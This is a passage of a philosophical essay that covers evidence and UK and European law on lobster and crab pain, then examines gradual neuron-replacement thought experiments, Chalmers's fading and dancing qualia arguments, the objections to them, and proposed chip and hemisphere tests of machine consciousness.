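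The sceptics' strongest objection is that there has been little replication. One team reported that prawns groomed an antenna treated with acid. Puri and Faulkes saw no such grooming in three other species and found no consistent response to acid in nerves from crayfish antennae. Much of the work on trade-offs comes from one laboratory, Elwood's in Belfast. One can reply that a negative result in a different species is not a failure to replicate the original, and that some findings have wider support. Five studies suggest that true crabs protect the part of the body that is hurt. In one, crabs with an irritant in one claw rubbed it with the other, and when walking they put the untreated claw down about four times as often as the treated one. In another laboratory, marbled crayfish that received shocks in a part of a maze they had preferred then avoided it, even 24 hours later.

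There is thus a realistic chance that crabs feel pain, and that lobsters do too, though the evidence for lobsters is weaker. None of this evidence depends on the stomach circuit.

### The law on lobsters

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises all decapods, including lobsters, as sentient. According to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021), the government extended the bill to decapods after the review by Birch and colleagues. The Act created a committee to examine whether government policy takes proper account of animals' welfare, and ministers must respond to its reports. The Act does not prohibit any treatment of lobsters. Decapods are still outside the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the main law against cruelty, an exclusion that Crustacean Compassion's *Join the #PodSquad* (2026) criticises.

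In December 2025 the government published an animal welfare strategy for England that calls boiling lobsters alive "not an acceptable killing method", according to Plant Based News' *Will The UK Finally Ban Boiling Crabs Alive For Food?*. The strategy is a policy paper and did not itself ban the practice, but it promises guidance on which methods comply with existing rules, which require people who kill animals to avoid causing unnecessary pain. The Welsh Government has since said that it does not consider boiling animals alive acceptable, as Neve reports in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*. An expert committee is also reviewing the welfare of decapods throughout the UK supply chain.

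Switzerland, Norway and New Zealand are among the countries that already ban live boiling. Italy has no national rule on it, but its highest court of appeal ruled in 2017 that displaying live lobsters on ice with their claws tied can be criminal mistreatment. Il Fatto Alimentare's *Benessere animale, stop alla bollitura di aragoste vive in Inghilterra* adds that the city of Parma responded in 2021 by banning the cooking of live crustaceans.

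Such laws make sense if there is a realistic chance that lobsters can suffer, and they do not require proof. When the UK first protected the common octopus in scientific experiments in 1993, the chairman of its advisory committee had written that the evidence was too weak for certainty but that the animal should get the benefit of the doubt. (Whether a chance of suffering is enough to create an obligation is a moral question, which the evidence about crabs cannot answer.)

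These laws also do not presuppose that a lobster is a person. People may still catch, sell and eat lobsters, and the rules on slaughter concern how people kill them. Birch and colleagues recommend electrocuting lobsters with a specialist device, or splitting the whole body, since the ganglia run along its length. A legislator could support all of this while believing that lobsters never think about themselves or their future.

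## Replacing a whole brain, neuron by neuron

No surgeon has replaced a part of the brain that consciousness depends on, so philosophers have had to imagine an operation that gradually replaces neurons with electronics until no living neuron is left. The person in this thought experiment walks and talks as before, but philosophers disagree about whether she still has experiences.

Neither answer would support the argument from cheap parts, because the patient was conscious before the surgery began, even though each of her neurons was replaceable. The answer matters more for the finished electronic brain, because it would settle whether that brain is conscious.

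### Four versions of the operation

The story grew out of a dispute over whether computers can think. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for thinking, and that only brains and machines with equivalent "internal causal powers" can think. In *The ‘causal power’ of machines* (1980), a reply in the same journal, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, but would eventually stop meaning anything by it.

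Pylyshyn found this astonishing and meant it as an objection to Searle. Searle had compared thinking to producing milk, which nobody expects just any material to do. Pylyshyn replied that milk is a substance with a particular chemistry, and that meaning is not a substance the brain secretes. But his example is about meaning, not experience, and a reader who isn't astonished can accept the result.

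Cuda (1985) applied the story to consciousness. He addressed people who think the mind is physical but reject functionalism because it implies that things like a brain simulator made of water pipes would be conscious. In his version, surgeons replace the neurons of a man called Fred, one at a time, with tiny people who know neurophysiology well and have devices that can read and change the state of a neuron. The result is at least as strange as the water pipes, but anyone who denies that it has experiences must say at what point Fred stopped having them.

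Moravec considered the operation a real and desirable prospect. His article *After Life* (1989), adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, describes what an animal learns as information held in the changeable connections between its cells. In the book, the patient is awake and has a button that switches between a clump of neurons and its simulation. She presses it several times and should feel no difference. The surgeon then makes the change permanent and moves on to the next clump.

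Mark Gubrud, who writes about emerging technologies, objects that the victim of a sudden explosion wouldn't notice any difference either. A patient's failure to notice a loss shows nothing if nobody is left to notice it. Gubrud also argues that the operation would kill the patient and leave a copy. This objection is weaker because it concerns personal identity, and a copy could be fully conscious without being the same person as the patient.

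In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle described three possible outcomes of the replacement. The chips might preserve both the patient's mental life and her behaviour. Her consciousness might instead shrink to nothing while her behaviour stayed the same. When the doctors hold up something red, she wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. Or her mental life might continue while she gradually became paralysed. Özkural's *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2018) describes Searle as maintaining that experience would gradually vanish, but Searle offered this as only one of the three possibilities. He wanted to show that mental life and behaviour can each exist without the other.

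### Dave, Joe and Robot

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) gave a reason to expect the first of Searle's outcomes, in which nothing is lost. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. His argument depends on specifying exactly what the artificial parts must do.

Chalmers specifies a functional organization by listing a system's components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another. If component *i* is in state *s*ᵢ(*t*) at time *t*, and *u*(*t*) is the input from outside, each rule has the form

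$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t), \dots, s_n(t), u(t)\big)$$

and similar rules produce the outputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if their components correspond, follow the same rules and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the condition about states, a man asleep could count as an isomorph of his twin who is awake. The components must also be small enough for the rules to fix everything the system would do in any situation. Chalmers thinks that single neurons are probably small enough.

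He developed the argument further in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). The person at the start of the series is Chalmers himself, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls him Dave, which makes the story easier to follow. Dave is at a noisy basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot, a functional isomorph of Dave made of silicon, has no experiences.
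2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot. Each has one more silicon part than the last, and all are functional isomorphs of Dave.
3. Dave has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so along the series experience either vanishes in a single step or fades.
4. It does not vanish in a single step.
5. It does not fade.
6. So the supposition is false, and Robot has experiences.

Speaks's lecture notes, *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (2018), shorten this argument to two premises. The first is that if a system like Robot could lack experiences, then experience could fade. The second is that experience could not fade. The longer version is more useful because critics have attacked premises 3, 4 and 5 separately. Chalmers says that the laws of nature very probably rule out a Robot without experiences, not that it would be a contradiction. He calls his case a plausibility argument, not a proof.

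In the series, the first chip has sensors that convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and effectors that convert its digital output back into electrical and chemical signals. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can communicate through a digital link, so only chips at the edge of the silicon region need sensors and effectors.

If experience vanished in a single step, a surgeon could swap one neuron for its chip and back again, and the person's whole experience of colour and sound would disappear and return each time. Chalmers thinks any particular threshold, such as 25 or 50 per cent silicon, would be arbitrary. Such a sudden change would also be unlike anything else in nature, since in every known fundamental law one quantity depends smoothly on another.

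Sebastián and Martínez (2024) reply with an equation in which a small change does have a large effect. Let *H* be the vividness of experience and *L* a rescaled measure of the number of active neurons:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = LH + H^3 - H^5$$

Vividness holds steady where the right-hand side is zero. This happens at *H* = 0 and where *H*² = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*))/2, which has no real solution when *L* is below −1/4. So vividness can stay at about 0.71 or higher until *L* reaches −1/4, but any further decrease in *L* makes it drop to zero. Mogensen rejects Chalmers's argument but does not accept this reply. He points out that *H* still passes through every intermediate value as it falls, and that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation.

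For the fifth premise, Chalmers considers Joe, who is halfway along the series. If experience fades, Joe might see tepid pink and murky brown where Dave sees bright red and yellow, and hear a distant rumble where Dave hears a roaring crowd. But Joe has the same organization as Dave, so he exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If judging is a matter of what the brain's parts do, he also sincerely judges that his experiences are vivid. He would then be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing, even though he was conscious, rational and attentive.

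Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Experience often fades in ordinary life, for instance as people fall asleep, but then their functioning changes too, and drowsy people don't insist that they are wide awake. Joe also gets round Gubrud's objection about the explosion. Chalmers accepts that a system with no experiences at all might wrongly claim to have them, since there would be nobody there to be mistaken. Joe is still conscious, so somebody is mistaken. (How often conscious people are badly mistaken about their experiences is itself a matter of dispute.)

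Searle's patient who silently panics is supposed not to be mistaken about her own experience, because she knows that she is going blind. Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could account for this knowledge. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when she was enjoying the game, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips are panicking. Chalmers's argument does not apply to the patient who ends up paralysed, because she is not a functional isomorph of her former self.

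Chalmers extends the argument beyond silicon by letting the surgeon replace neurons with tiny people, as Cuda did, and then combining their jobs until one person does all the work by keeping records on paper. He concludes that if the causal organization is preserved, the whole system has experiences, though they do not belong to the person doing the paperwork. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject one of the premises. Chalmers answers that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion cells produce experience, and yet they do. His answer weakens the objection but does not remove it, because each of us knows that our own brain has experiences, and nobody knows this about any system run on paper.

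The fading qualia argument leaves open whether Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. Chalmers addresses this with a second argument, about dancing qualia. If Dave and Robot saw different colours, at least one of the ten steps between them would have to change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue. The systems before and after that step would share at least nine tenths of their parts. A surgeon could install the silicon version of the tenth that differs in Dave's head as a backup, with a switch much like Moravec's button. Each time someone flipped the switch, the colour Dave saw in the uniforms would change, but he would notice nothing. Chalmers considered this the more powerful argument in 1995, but according to Mogensen he now thinks it is the weaker one.

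If both arguments work, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences exactly like those of the original. Chalmers calls this the principle of organizational invariance.

### What counts as an exact substitute

The principle is a conditional claim about what a functional isomorph of a brain would experience if there were one. As Mogensen notes, it could be true even if Godfrey-Smith and Cao are right to doubt that anything without living cells could be such an isomorph. Chalmers thinks practical obstacles, such as a lack of room for the chips, do not affect the principle, because gradual replacement will be possible between some systems and it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for those.

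The San Diego circuit copied one rhythm of the lobster neuron it replaced. The living neuron also responds to dopamine and other chemicals, so the two follow different rules and are not functional isomorphs in Chalmers's sense. His argument therefore does not apply to the hybrid circuit.

Suppose a future laboratory built an exact electronic isomorph of a lobster, including its brain. By Chalmers's principle, the copy would have experiences if and only if the lobster did, because each is an isomorph of the other. Even a perfect replacement would therefore not show whether lobsters are conscious.

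Özkural warns that a device could reproduce all of a brain's electrical signals and still miss part of the experience, if chemical events are part of it. If chemistry matters because it changes how neurons fire later, a device that ignores it follows different rules and is not an isomorph, so Chalmers can agree with the warning. Alternatively, chemistry could matter to experience without changing what the neurons do. Özkural leans towards this view and expects a simulated brain's experiences to have the same structure as a human's but a different texture, like a film transferred from 35-millimetre stock to a digital file. Anyone who takes this view has to explain why Dave would not notice the texture changing when someone flipped the switch.

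A recording is not an exact substitute either, however accurate it is. Suppose that engineers log every state of every part of Robot's brain during one minute of the game. They then build another brain in which each part plays back its own log and ignores everything else. Shown the same minute of the game, the two brains go through the same states and produce the same words. But the parts of the replaying brain follow the rule

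$$s_i(t+1) = r_i(t+1)$$

where *r*ᵢ is the recorded list of states for part *i*. The states of the other parts and the input have dropped out of the right-hand side. If the ball flew into the crowd, Robot would duck, while the replaying brain would go on admiring the uniforms. The two are not isomorphs, so Chalmers's principle does not imply that the replaying brain has any experiences.

The computer scientist Mark Bishop has tried to use replayed signals against Chalmers. Suppose engineers replace Robot's parts with replaying ones, one at a time, while the recorded minute runs. If Robot is conscious and the replaying brain is not, experience must vanish suddenly or fade during the swap, even though every state and word is the same as before. Chalmers then seems to face the dilemma he posed himself.

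Chalmers can answer that a half-swapped Robot is not like Joe. If a friend unexpectedly asked what colour the referee's shirt was, Joe would answer as well as Dave. The half-recorded system could not, and its apparent judgements would partly be playback. Chalmers claims only that rational, unimpaired beings judge their experiences correctly, and this system is badly impaired. Bishop's side can object that experience during that minute should depend on what happens in it, not on what would have happened if a friend had asked a question. But what happens also differs, because activity in one part of Robot causes activity in the next, which is not true of the replaying brain. Chalmers's answer is good, though it commits him to saying that experience can disappear while a system's words stay exactly the same.

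### Why no step need be the last conscious one

Mogensen himself denies the third premise, that experience must either vanish in a single step or fade. He asks what someone who holds a biological theory of consciousness should say about the series from Dave to Robot. On such a theory, an experience is a certain kind of activity in living nerve tissue, just as water is H₂O and not any clear, drinkable liquid.

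Mogensen assumes that Dave's whole experience of the game is a single brain-wide pattern of activity, which ties together many groups of neurons. It remains the same pattern as chips replace neurons, because the chips keep the same signals going. Only the material changes, so it becomes less and less clear that this is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, though there is never a bronze of anyone else there.

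"Brain activity" is a vague term, like "heap". It clearly applies when only a few parts are silicon and clearly doesn't when all of them are, but in between there is no fact about whether it applies. If the experience is the brain activity, then in the middle of the series there is also no fact about whether the experience is still there. So it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience in its place, such as one of tepid pink. Joe may still claim to be conscious, but he is no longer a definitely conscious person who is wrong about his experiences. Nobody has evidence of how reliable borderline conscious beings are about their own experiences, since there are no agreed examples of such beings.

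An illustration with invented numbers may help. Divide Dave's pattern into 100 units, and suppose that the meaning of "brain activity" allows any cut-off from 40 to 60. With a cut-off of *k*, the pattern counts as brain activity as long as no more than *k* units are silicon. This gives 21 whole-number cut-offs. According to supervaluationism, one of the main theories of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true on every permissible cut-off, false if it is true on none, and otherwise neither. Some versions also give the statement a degree of truth, which here can be the share of cut-offs on which it is true. After *n* replacements, the statement that the system has Dave's experience is true to the degree

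$$d(n) = \frac{\text{number of cut-offs } k \text{ from 40 to 60 with } k \ge n}{21}$$

After 30 replacements, the statement is true on all 21 cut-offs, so its degree of truth is 1. After 50, it is true on the 11 cut-offs from 50 to 60, so the degree is 11/21, or about 0.52. After 70, it is true on none of them, so the degree is 0. Each replacement from the 41st to the 61st lowers the degree by 1/21, or about 0.05. A degree of 0.52 does not mean that the colours look half as bright, or that there is a 52 per cent chance of an experience.

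The statement that the 50-replacement stage is the last one with the experience is true only if the cut-off is exactly 50, so its degree of truth is 1/21. The degree is the same for every other stage from 40 to 60, and zero for stages outside that range. So no particular stage is truly the last one with the experience. But the statement that *some* stage is the last is true on every cut-off, so supervaluationists have to call it true. Mogensen acknowledges this awkward result.

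For readers who dislike it, and for those who think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, he also defends a sudden disappearance. Suppose someone writes over and over that Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing less hard with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright, until there is no longer a sentence on the page. In the same way, the brain activity that carries an experience might decay while the colours in the experience stay vivid until it disappears.

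Whether this answers Chalmers depends on what experience is. If experience is something more than brain activity, and a law of nature connects the two, then its sudden disappearance is a jump in that law, as Chalmers says. If experience just is brain activity, no such law is needed, and the jump is only in which things the term "brain activity" covers. Someone who already accepts a biological theory is entitled to use Mogensen's defence. He aims to show that such a person can resist Chalmers's argument, not that silicon lacks experiences.

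### Testing the two assumptions

Mogensen assumes that consciousness can have borderline cases and that an experience is a pattern across the whole brain. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, feel that consciousness has no borderline cases. Half-sleep is not a counterexample, because even the dimmest experience is definitely an experience. Mogensen answers that there are few explicit arguments for their view. He adds that evolution led from single cells to human beings by very small changes, so it is hard to believe in a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one. The feeling that there must be one may come from trying to imagine a borderline case from the inside, which always means imagining a definite experience. Insisting on a sharp line also comes close to assuming that consciousness is not brain activity, which the biological theorist has no reason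 to grant.

The assumption about the whole brain is easier to challenge. It matters if the surgeon first replaces all the neurons that encode visual information. If the activity behind hearing were conscious by itself, Joe would then still hear the crowd but have no visual experience, yet he would go on describing the uniforms. He would again be a conscious person who was badly wrong about his experiences. Mogensen avoids this with what he calls neural holism, on which no part of the pattern is conscious except as part of a brain-wide pattern of activity. Joe then could not keep his auditory experience after losing his visual experience. Neural holism still allows people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex to have experiences. Their neurons form a brain-wide pattern that contains no visual information, whereas in Joe the chips still supply it.

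Holism would explain why what a person sees and hears at one moment belongs to a single experience, and Chalmers accepts a version of it, with some caveats. Other researchers, however, think visual experience depends only on activity at the back of the brain. Mogensen replies that such local activity may not be available for a person to report, so these theories undermine Chalmers's trust in people's judgements about their experiences. He grants that it may be possible to reject holism without undermining that trust.

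Holism also has the stranger consequence that disconnecting a perfectly working device could restore a person's consciousness. Suppose the surgeon replaces Dave's whole left hemisphere with silicon and leaves the right one alive. For a holist, it may then be indeterminate whether Dave has any experiences, because about half the pattern is in silicon. But some people who have lost the left hemisphere are plainly conscious. If the surgeon now cut every connection to the silicon half, Dave's right hemisphere should form a complete pattern of living activity, and he would definitely be conscious again. A holist can accept this without contradiction (in integrated information theory, a part's consciousness also depends on the larger system around it), but it would be more natural to say that the living hemisphere was conscious all along.

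I think Chalmers's best answer would start near the beginning of the series, where Mogensen's account gives a definite result. Suppose the neurons encoding visual information make up 20 of the 100 units, and the surgeon has replaced exactly those. The pattern still counts as brain activity on every cut-off, so Dave definitely has his whole experience, including the red and yellow of the uniforms. Yet everything that encodes those colours is now silicon. Mogensen's account therefore allows silicon to carry all of a person's visual experience, as long as enough of the rest of the brain is alive.

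The surgeon then replaces the neurons for sounds and smells, and after 61 replacements Dave definitely sees nothing. The chips that carried the red of the uniforms have not changed, and they send and receive the same signals as before. A holist can say that the chips carried the red only as parts of a living whole, which is no longer living. But this explains the loss of colour only by what the other parts are made of, and Chalmers can reasonably ask why that should matter when all the parts still do the same things.

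## Whether the person replaced could notice a change

Chalmers's argument depends on the claim that Joe, the man halfway between Dave and Robot, could not be badly wrong about how vivid his own experiences are, because he is conscious and rational. The claim looks safe in ordinary life, since people who lose the sight of an eye usually notice soon and complain. It is natural to expect that a patient whose neurons a surgeon is replacing with chips would also notice if her experience were fading, and would tell the surgeon to stop.

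If the chips are exact substitutes, the patient will not say that she notices a change. Neurons control the movements of the tongue and throat that produce speech. Each chip sends its neighbours the signals that the old neuron would have sent, so the neighbours do what they would have done, and the patient says what she would have said without the replacement.

Let *W* stand for the patient's words "Everything looks as bright as ever". Their weight as evidence is the ratio

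$$\frac{P(W \mid \text{experience remains})}{P(W \mid \text{experience has gone})} = 1$$

Suppose someone thinks before the operation that the patient's experience is equally likely to be preserved or not. They should still think so after a thousand interviews in which the patient reports no change. The interviews could favor one outcome only if experience acted on neurons in some way that a copy of their physical inputs and outputs would miss. So neither believers in silicon minds nor doubters can cite what the patient says as evidence.

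In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides objects to the dancing qualia argument because brains may be partly random. A brain region and its silicon backup could then drift into different states, and the patient might notice a flicker when switched quickly between them, as if watching alternate frames from two slightly different films. The correction is fair, because in a noisy brain an exact copy guarantees only the same probability of each report. But switching between two living copies of the region would produce the same flicker, so the flicker would not be evidence about silicon.

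### The chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed asking the patient. In a guest post on a philosophy blog, Schneider (2016) imagines that in 2045 surgeons replace a part of your brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a microchip while you are awake. If part of your visual field disappears, you will probably notice, which would be a sign that the chip is the wrong material for consciousness. In *Artificial You*, Schneider adds that neuroscientists should check carefully for changes. If ten years of attempts with every available kind of chip always left some deficit, she would take this as strong evidence that machines built from such chips are not conscious. Success would show only that chips of this kind can support experience in the right surroundings, because a machine made of them might still have the wrong design.

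*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a version in which the surgeon suppresses the living region while the chip does its work. This avoids a weakness of Moravec's button, which overrides the output of neurons that may still be active.

Schneider does not expect real chips to be exact substitutes, so her patient's report could change, but it is less clear what a change would show. Suppose the patient says that the left half of her view has gone dark. The living neurons that control her speech have behaved differently, so the chip must have sent them different signals than the old tissue would have. The chip has failed to do the tissue's job, which could by itself explain the loss. Ten years of such failures would suggest that engineers cannot make chips do what this tissue does, but would not show that a chip which did it perfectly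 would lack experience.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish two views that are easy to confuse in this test. The first is that living tissue processes information in ways that nothing else can, and that consciousness needs that processing. The second is that silicon could do all the same processing and still have no experience. Repeated failures of the chip test would give some support to the first view. No result could support the second, which Klatzmann and Doerig call untestable but possibly true.

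They also argue that the second view would cast doubt on a real patient's report, that of a blind woman who saw points of light when electrodes stimulated her visual cortex. That goes too far, because her visual cortex was alive, so someone who thinks experience requires living tissue can believe her. The doubt would arise only if a device had taken over the cortex's function.

### Trusting a partly silicon witness

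Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection, which they call the audience problem, is that even when a patient passes, Schneider gives people who doubt that silicon can be conscious no ground for trusting what patients say during the replacement. People who already believe it can be conscious don't need the test. Doubters must distrust a fully electronic brain that claims to be conscious, since otherwise they could simply ask one. But a brain with one or two living neurons left makes the same claim for almost the same reasons, so without some further ground, doubters should distrust it too.

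She could answer that the early patients' brains are still nearly all living tissue. One small chip is unlikely to abolish anyone's consciousness or intelligence, so the patient should be able to judge what has happened using the rest of the brain. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply with a deliberately crude model, in which the brain has an introspection module that detects experiences by sending queries to other regions. Region B normally hosts the feeling of thirst, and a chip has replaced it. When the module queries the chip, the chip returns the signal that living tissue would have returned, and the patient concludes that they feel thirsty. The module is still living tissue and works as it always did, but it would have received that signal whether or not the patient felt any thirst.

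Schneider considered "sham" chips that would fool a patient into thinking her experience is intact. She expected them to take a good deal of extra engineering, so people would know when someone had built one. In the thirst example, no extra work is needed, because an engineer who copies all of a region's outputs also copies the ones that lead the rest of the brain to judge that the region's experience is present.

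The patient's report could be doubted even if introspection cannot be wrong. Some philosophers hold that it cannot be wrong because a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about. But the patient might be producing the words that introspection would have produced without introspecting at all.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, applies the same reasoning to Joe. We can extend our trust in Dave forward along the series or our doubts about Robot back along it, and the set-up favours neither direction. Schwitzgebel answers the dancing qualia argument in a similar way. If flipping the switch changed what Dave experienced, Dave would be like someone with excellent eyesight who calls a red tree green because she is looking at it through a device that turns its red light green. In *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, Schwitzgebel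 writes that gradual replacement may be exactly the kind of situation in which we should expect introspection to fail. He does not dispute Chalmers's conclusion, but he thinks other arguments support it better.

Chalmers could reply that his argument doesn't rely on Joe's testimony, since we know from the design what Joe will say. He claims that conscious, rational minds are unlikely to be so wrong about their own experience. But all the evidence for that claim comes from people whose brains are entirely alive. If experience depends on living tissue, their introspection has never been tested in a case like Joe's, and we can infer little about him from its reliability in them.

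Someone who doubts the replaced person's testimony must also explain why she trusts her own. If a chip with no experience can send the message "vivid red", then the same message in an ordinary brain might not depend on experience either. A biological theorist can answer that in a living brain, the activity that sends the message is the experience. This answer is harder to give for someone who thinks that experience is something over and above brain activity. The testimony objection is therefore most useful to people who think that experience is itself a biological process.

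### Block and Chalmers on malfunction

Chalmers restricts his claim to beings with no "functional pathology", and he says Joe has none because Joe's processes work exactly as Dave's do. The philosopher Ned Block disputed this in a 2023 book. As Mogensen reports, Block thinks it natural to say that Joe does have a pathology, since the processes he uses to examine his experiences give completely wrong results. Block adds that Chalmers begs the question if he defines a malfunction as a difference in functional organization.

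The disagreement depends on what introspection is for. A bank clerk who runs every check correctly and still accepts a perfect forgery has done her job if it is to run the checks, but not if it is to keep forged notes out. Joe's introspection likewise goes through all its usual steps, but it has failed if its purpose is to tell him what he is experiencing. Block's description is at least as natural as Chalmers's, so Chalmers cannot use the word "pathology" to rule out error. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs firmer assumptions about introspection, although he would not be surprised if someone supplied them, because something about Joe is plainly bizarre. Schwitzgebel quotes Block as writing that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability".

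### Patients who are wrong about what they see

Some conscious people are badly wrong about their own sight. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual cortex on both sides, often from a stroke, makes a person blind, yet she insists that she can see. Patients describe things that are not there, walk into furniture, and blame the lighting or their glasses. In 1899 the neurologist Gabriel Anton described a patient called Ursula Mercz, a seamstress, who took no notice of her blindness but was upset that she had trouble finding words. She could evidently still judge some aspects of her own condition.

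Some people with a paralysed limb also deny that it is paralysed. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran wrote about a woman he called Mrs Dodds, whose left arm was paralysed by a stroke. When he asked her to touch his nose with her left hand, the hand didn't move, but she told him that she was touching his nose. He asked whether she could see this, and she said yes, and that her hand was less than an inch from his face. Ramachandran ran cold water into another patient's left ear, which stimulates the balance system on that side. She then admitted that her arm had been paralysed for days. Hours later she was denying it again, and she remembered telling him that she was fine.

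These patients weaken the idea that a conscious person's sincere reports about her own experience must be roughly right. They also count against Schneider's assumption that a patient would probably notice a missing part of her visual field, because a badly made chip could disturb the processes she needs to notice it. But Schneider's neuroscientists should be able to detect this failure by asking the patient to count fingers.

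These cases apply only partly to Joe. A blind woman who walks into a table functions differently from a sighted one, and a doctor can discover her mistake without knowing anything about her experience. Joe, however, catches a ball as well as Dave does. The cold water probably worked because some part of the patient's brain had already registered the paralysis. Joe's brain has no such record to recover, since it is in the same functional states as Dave's. It is also uncertain how wrong the patients are. Someone with Anton's syndrome may have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight, in which case she does have visual experience but is wrong about its source.

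Chalmers can therefore keep his claim, because he limited it to people whose functioning is intact. But the claim loses some of its support, since people can clearly be conscious and sincere and still make large errors. Nobody can test the restricted claim on patients, because a patient with intact functioning would give doctors no sign of any error.

### An artificial hemisphere

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed a more ambitious test: replace one hemisphere of a person's brain with a machine, connect it to the remaining hemisphere, and ask whether the person sees both halves of the view. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, so a person who loses a hemisphere can't see the half it handled. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, starts from Roger Sperry's work on split-brain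 patients, in whom surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Sperry concluded that these patients have two separate streams of consciousness. Watanabe reasons that if each hemisphere can support its own stream, one could test a machine in place of one of them. Watanabe (2024), in *Creating Conscious Machines*, describes the test as "seeing for ourselves".

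According to a project page at the University of Tokyo, the team would build a large network of artificial spiking neurons, take its starting connections from detailed maps of real brains, and train it. They would check that it recognises objects and that its activity resembles a mammal's. Surgeons would then cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles of nerve fibres and insert a flat chip with electrodes on both faces. A coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the chip, so that it could read their signals and send signals into them.

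If the subject reports one continuous view, we could conclude, according to *Career Exploration*, a page from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, that there is consciousness in the mechanical hemisphere and that it is linked with the consciousness in the living one. This would be impressive because, unlike existing implants, the device would be doing the work of missing cortex. An exact substitute would be certain to succeed, but this machine might fail because it would only embody someone's hypothesis about what matters. If two machines recognised objects equally well but only one gave the subject a whole view, researchers would learn something about what a hemisphere must do to restore that view.

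A sceptic could still say that the living hemisphere produces the whole experience and the machine only triggers it, as electrodes triggered the points of light that the blind woman saw. Watanabe's design partly answers this, because the machine would communicate only through the fibres that a living hemisphere uses. The testimony objection is harder to answer. A living hemisphere that received the right signals would judge that the view was complete whether or not anything was seeing the other half. Taking part oneself would not help, since Joe is sure of his own experiences too. A sceptic might even accept that the machine hemisphere has experiences, but say that it has them only as part of a mostly living brain, as Mogensen's holism allows.

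The premise from split-brain research is also in dispute. *Split brain* (2017) reports extensive tests of two patients who, as the standard account predicts, could not compare things shown in opposite halves of the visual field. But they could respond to things in either half with either hand or in speech, and the paper's title calls their consciousness undivided. Two patients cannot settle the question, but if they are typical, people can be aware of both sides without the corpus callosum, and a report of both sides is weaker evidence that each hemisphere has its own experiences.

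A negative result would be even harder to interpret, because the machine might have a separate stream of experience that the interface had failed to join to the subject's. The subject would then be unaware of it.

The interface is far beyond present implants. The corpus callosum has roughly 200 million fibres, while the array that let the blind woman see points of light had 96 electrodes. OIST's page gives a twenty-year horizon for uploading consciousness. In 2026, Klatzmann and Doerig still described replacing even one crucial brain region with a chip as an example that sounds far-fetched, and the closest real case they gave was the same 96-electrode implant.

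## Theories on which material or physical structure matters

A patient's reports cannot show whether a chip has preserved her experience, so predictions about replacing neurons must rely on theories of consciousness supported by other evidence, such as the difference between waking and dreamless sleep. These theories disagree about whether an artificial part only has to perform the right function, or must also have the right physical structure or be alive.

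### Where function is enough

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. It starts from the fact that most brain activity is unconscious. Many specialised processes run in parallel, handling such things as faces, grammar and balance. Information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a shared "workspace" that broadcasts it to the other processes, so that the person can remember it, talk about it and act on it. Neurons with long connections, many of them in the frontal and parietal cortex, are thought to do the broadcasting.

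If broadcasting is all that matters, a surgeon could replace any neuron in the brain without loss as long as the same information was still selected and broadcast to the same processes. Unlike Chalmers's functional isomorphs, the substitutes would not have to match individual neurons. A device that recognised faces by a different method could replace the face area if it sent the workspace the same results at the same times. A faulty chip in the face area might take away the patient's experience of faces, while one in the broadcasting network might leave her with no experience at all.

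Higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal and others have defended, hold that a mental state is conscious when the person represents herself as being in it. If her brain registers a red light but she does not represent herself as seeing it, she sees it unconsciously. A chip could therefore replace the colour area if the system that represents the person's own states still received the right signals. On some versions, representing oneself as being in a state is enough for the experience even when the state itself is missing. If so, nobody is deceived in Udell and Schwitzgebel's story of the thirst chip, because a patient whose brain represents her as thirsty in the right way feels thirsty, whatever happens in the chip.

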